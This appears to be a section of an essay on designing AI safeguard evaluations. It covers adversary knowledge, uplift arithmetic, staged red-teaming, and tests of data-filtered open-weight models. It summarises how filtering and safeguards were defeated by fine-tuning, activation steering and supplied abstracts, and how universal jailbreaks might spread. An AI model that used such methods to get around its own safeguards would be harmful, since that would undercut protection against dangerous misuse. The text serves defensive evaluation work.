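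Evaluators can partly correct for a poor assumption about what the adversary knows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving red-teamers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than they do. In privacy research, *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022) asks anyone who publishes its guarantee for a realistic adversary to publish the worst-case guarantee as well.

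### Testing a range of knowledge

An evaluator who reports results for many levels of knowledge leaves readers to find the adversary who worries them. Privacy researchers can do this with a formula. Swanberg and colleagues prove that if an attacker's guess had a probability q of being right without the release, then after a release with differential privacy its probability of being right is at most

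e^ε ÷ (e^ε − 1 + 1/q)

This gives the same limits as Kazan and colleagues' formula for whether someone is in a database, but it also covers goals such as guessing a password. When ε is 10, the guarantee offers almost no protection against an attacker who starts with even odds that someone is in the database, because the attacker could become more than 99.99% sure. It is still useful against an attacker whose guess at a password has a one in a million chance of being right, because that chance could rise to only about 2.2%. For attacks on several people at once, the formula requires the attacker's prior for each person to be independent of the others.

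Pufferfish also covers a stated set of priors, as does Glukhov and colleagues' cap on leakage. But nobody has a formula for how much a model helps people with different levels of knowledge do a dangerous task, so evaluators have to measure it at each level. The main drawback is the work this takes. Hong and colleagues needed 153 people and eight weeks to study novices alone, and still didn't get a clear answer.

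### A ten-step example

An invented example, which comes from no published evaluation, shows what a test at only one or two levels can miss. A task has ten necessary steps. The adversary knows each step with probability p, independently of the others, and a model supplies eight of the ten. Without the model, the adversary must know all ten steps. With it, they need to know only the other two, so

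uplift = p² − p¹⁰

| p | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | almost 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.249 |
| 0.82 | 0.137 | 0.672 | 0.535 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.980 | 0.076 |

Uplift peaks when p is about 0.82. A novice at 0.05 almost always lacks at least one of the two remaining steps, and an expert at 0.99 rarely needs help. An evaluation that tested only these two adversaries would measure an uplift of at most 0.076, about a seventh of the true maximum.

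Real trials can fall at the bottom of this range. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which 20 people without science backgrounds tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used a model called Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and the developers concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. This may be right, but the test doesn't show how much either model would help a biology graduate. In the ten-step example, ten adversaries at 0.05 would all fail about 98% of the time even with the model's help, while about seven in ten adversaries at 0.82 would succeed with it.

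The location of the peak also depends on how evaluators define uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides success with the model by success without it. It suggests designing studies to detect the smallest ratio that would be a safety concern, and gives five as an example. By this measure, the adversary at p = 0.05 has the greatest uplift in the table, a factor of about 26 billion, but still fails 399 times in 400. At p = 0.9, success rises from 35% to 81%, but the ratio is only 2.3, which is below five. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting both success rates, so that readers can calculate the difference or the ratio.

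#### When the steps are related or unequal

People tend to learn related steps together, so their knowledge of each step is rarely independent. If an adversary knows either all ten steps or none, the model makes no difference at any value of p, because anyone who knows the two steps the model lacks can already do the task. But an adversary who knows only those two steps will always fail without the model and always succeed with it. Two testers with the same overall expertise could therefore get very different results, depending on how well their knowledge fills the gaps in the model's.

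The number of steps a model supplies can also be misleading. Suppose eight of the steps are easy, and the adversary knows each with probability 0.9. The other two are hard, and the adversary knows each with probability 0.1. Without a model, the chance of success is about 0.4%. A model that supplies all eight easy steps raises that chance only to 1%, but one that supplies just the two hard steps raises it to 43%.

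Studies of ordinary work also suggest that evaluators can't assume who will gain most from AI. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews research in which beginners gained most when AI supplied expertise they lacked. Inexperienced sales agents gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones. But AI could be harmful when users had to judge its answers themselves. On a task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were less likely to reach the correct answer than those who didn't.

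### A staged evaluation

An evaluator can combine the three approaches. All testers should know how the safeguard works, because that knowledge can only help an attacker. Their knowledge of the subject should vary, because the peak could be at any level. Evidence about likely attackers can help the evaluator decide how wide a range of subject knowledge to test and how much weight to give each result.

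The evaluator starts by listing the side information an attacker could have, such as papers, training in the subject, skill with AI models, other models, and data for fine-tuning. Each entry should be specific enough that someone else could repeat the test, for example "these ten papers" instead of "the literature". Descriptions of people should be just as specific. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets both a minimum and a maximum level of education and experience for its non-experts. With only a maximum, the group could include people who had never studied any science.

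Testers then receive the items in stages, starting with the fewest, because they can't forget what they have read. They also improve with practice, so evaluators need either a new group at each stage or a comparison group that goes through all the stages without the model.

The evaluator measures a baseline at every stage. Suppose testers succeed 5% of the time with no side information, 40% with a set of papers, and 50% with the papers and the model. The model adds ten percentage points, but an evaluator who measured the baseline only at the start would think the model added 45 points. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the model alone. If the model does as well alone as with a person, the person may just be passing on its answers.

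Evaluators should also vary combinations of prior knowledge. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a hacking contest in which 64% of participants with strong AI skills but little contest experience reached intermediate or high scores. Only three participants had more contest experience but weak AI skills, and two of them completed at most one challenge. Three people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that testers with only one of these skills could make a model look less useful than it is.

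Testing every combination of prior knowledge is rarely practical. Eight items that a tester either has or lacks produce 256 combinations. An evaluator could first test the 28 possible pairs with language models playing the attacker, then use human testers for the pairs that weakened the safeguard most. This might miss a combination of three or more items that helps an attacker only when all of them are present.

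The results should include the smallest set of side information that defeated the safeguard and the largest set that it withstood, because nobody has tested it beyond that point. They should also include the success rates with and without the model at each stage. Partial progress can be informative even if almost nobody finishes the task. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group had no advantage in completing the core tasks, but it succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier than the internet group.

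A result of "no significant difference" isn't enough to show that a safeguard works. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. They also want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting such an effect, since missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

### Data filtering from start to finish

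Suppose a developer plans to release the weights of a model trained on data without hazardous biology, and claims that users can't obtain the missing knowledge from it. Because the weights will be public, testers should be able to modify the model as well as question it. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with several kinds of side information that would belong on the developer's list.

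| What the attacker has | Result for models protected only by filtering |
|---|---|
| The questions alone | No better than chance on the harder version of the test |
| 16 solved examples | Safer than an unfiltered model, but less safe than one with circuit breaking |
| The ability to alter the model's activations | Fails on multiple-choice questions, withstands the harder version |
| Wikipedia articles for fine-tuning | No change |
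| 300 million tokens of biology papers for fine-tuning | Largely withstands |
| The abstract that contains the answer | Fails |

Altering the activations didn't work on the harder test, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it helped the models guess better without restoring any knowledge. Testing one item at a time would also have missed the combination of fine-tuning and the abstract, which defeated even the model with both filtering and circuit breaking.

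No people took part in these tests, so the baselines are missing. To measure uplift, the developer could give three groups of testers a harmless task whose answer isn't in any single paper. One group would work without a model, another with the filtered model, and a third with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The results below are invented.

| What the testers have | No model | Filtered model | Unfiltered model |
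|---|---|---|---|
| No side information | 2% | 3% | 30% |
| The papers | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| The papers and a biology degree | 45% | 70% | 75% |
| The papers, a degree and text for fine-tuning | 45% | 75% | 75% |

The developer compares the filtered model with no model to find how much an attacker gains from the release. The gain is one percentage point for testers without side information, 20 for those with the papers and 25 for graduates with the papers. To find how much harm filtering prevents, the developer compares the filtered model with the unfiltered one. Filtering lowers success by 27 points in the first row, 20 in the second, five in the third and none in the last.

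A test of only the first row would make filtering look almost perfect. With all four rows, the developer can report that filtering still helps against people who have the papers, does little against graduates who have them, and fails against graduates who can also fine-tune the model. The table doesn't show how much of the change in the third row comes from the degree alone. To measure that, the developer would have to test graduates without the papers.

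### Objections to the procedure

Sweeney's k-anonymity failed because publishers couldn't list everything an outsider might know, and a staged evaluation also starts with a list of what the adversary might know. An incomplete list does less harm in an evaluation if the developer claims only what the tests covered. Evaluators can also rely less on foresight by describing what each item lets an attacker do. In the ten-step example, if testers receive a completed step, the result applies whether the adversary learned that step from a paper, a colleague, another model or a source the evaluator never thought of. The result doesn't cover a new method that avoids the step.

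Even a good list goes out of date, which is one reason the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends regular reassessment. Clymer and colleagues propose that red-teamers keep searching for jailbreaks after release, including on social media and black markets. They also simulated what would happen if a jailbreak that works on any request appeared. With their example settings, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, so a developer who could respond within one month would have time to act, though a faster kind of attack would leave less.

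Briefing testers can also spread hazardous knowledge, because a tester who learns part of a dangerous procedure still knows it after the evaluation ends. Evaluators can avoid some of this by recruiting people who already have the knowledge, but experts differ from novices in other ways, such as practical skill, which makes the effect of the knowledge harder to isolate. Publishing the study plan could spread the same information, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep such plans in restricted repositories and arrange independent reviews. Some stages will still be too dangerous to run, and the evaluator should report that testing stopped before them.

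Evaluators often use harmless substitute tasks instead, but these can mislead in either direction. Clymer and colleagues warn that testers may find the answers to substitute questions elsewhere on the internet, which would make a safeguard look weaker than it is. Hong and colleagues found that strong benchmark scores did not lead to a clear advantage in the laboratory, so a written test may make the danger look greater than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute only if it predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation in results. That could leave almost three-quarters unexplained, and nobody can safely check the prediction against the dangerous task. Substitutes are probably more reliable for comparing stages than for estimating the absolute level of risk.

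A strict enough standard would reject every useful model, because someone who knows nine of the ten steps and lacks only a fact from a school textbook could succeed with any model that supplies it. A realistic baseline handles this case, since the person could have looked the fact up. It doesn't handle a rare specialist who lacks one obscure step, and an evaluator who considers a wide enough range of adversaries will always find one. The decision then depends on how many such people there are and how much damage they could do. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) considers worst-case reasoning natural when the consequences would be immense, but notes that planning for the most likely outcome is often preferable. A rare specialist therefore deserves more weight in an evaluation of pandemic risk than in one of credit card fraud.

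Clymer and colleagues add that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. A safeguard that fails against a fully informed attacker may still be worth keeping. Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tested, but still recommend filters as one layer of defence because filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.
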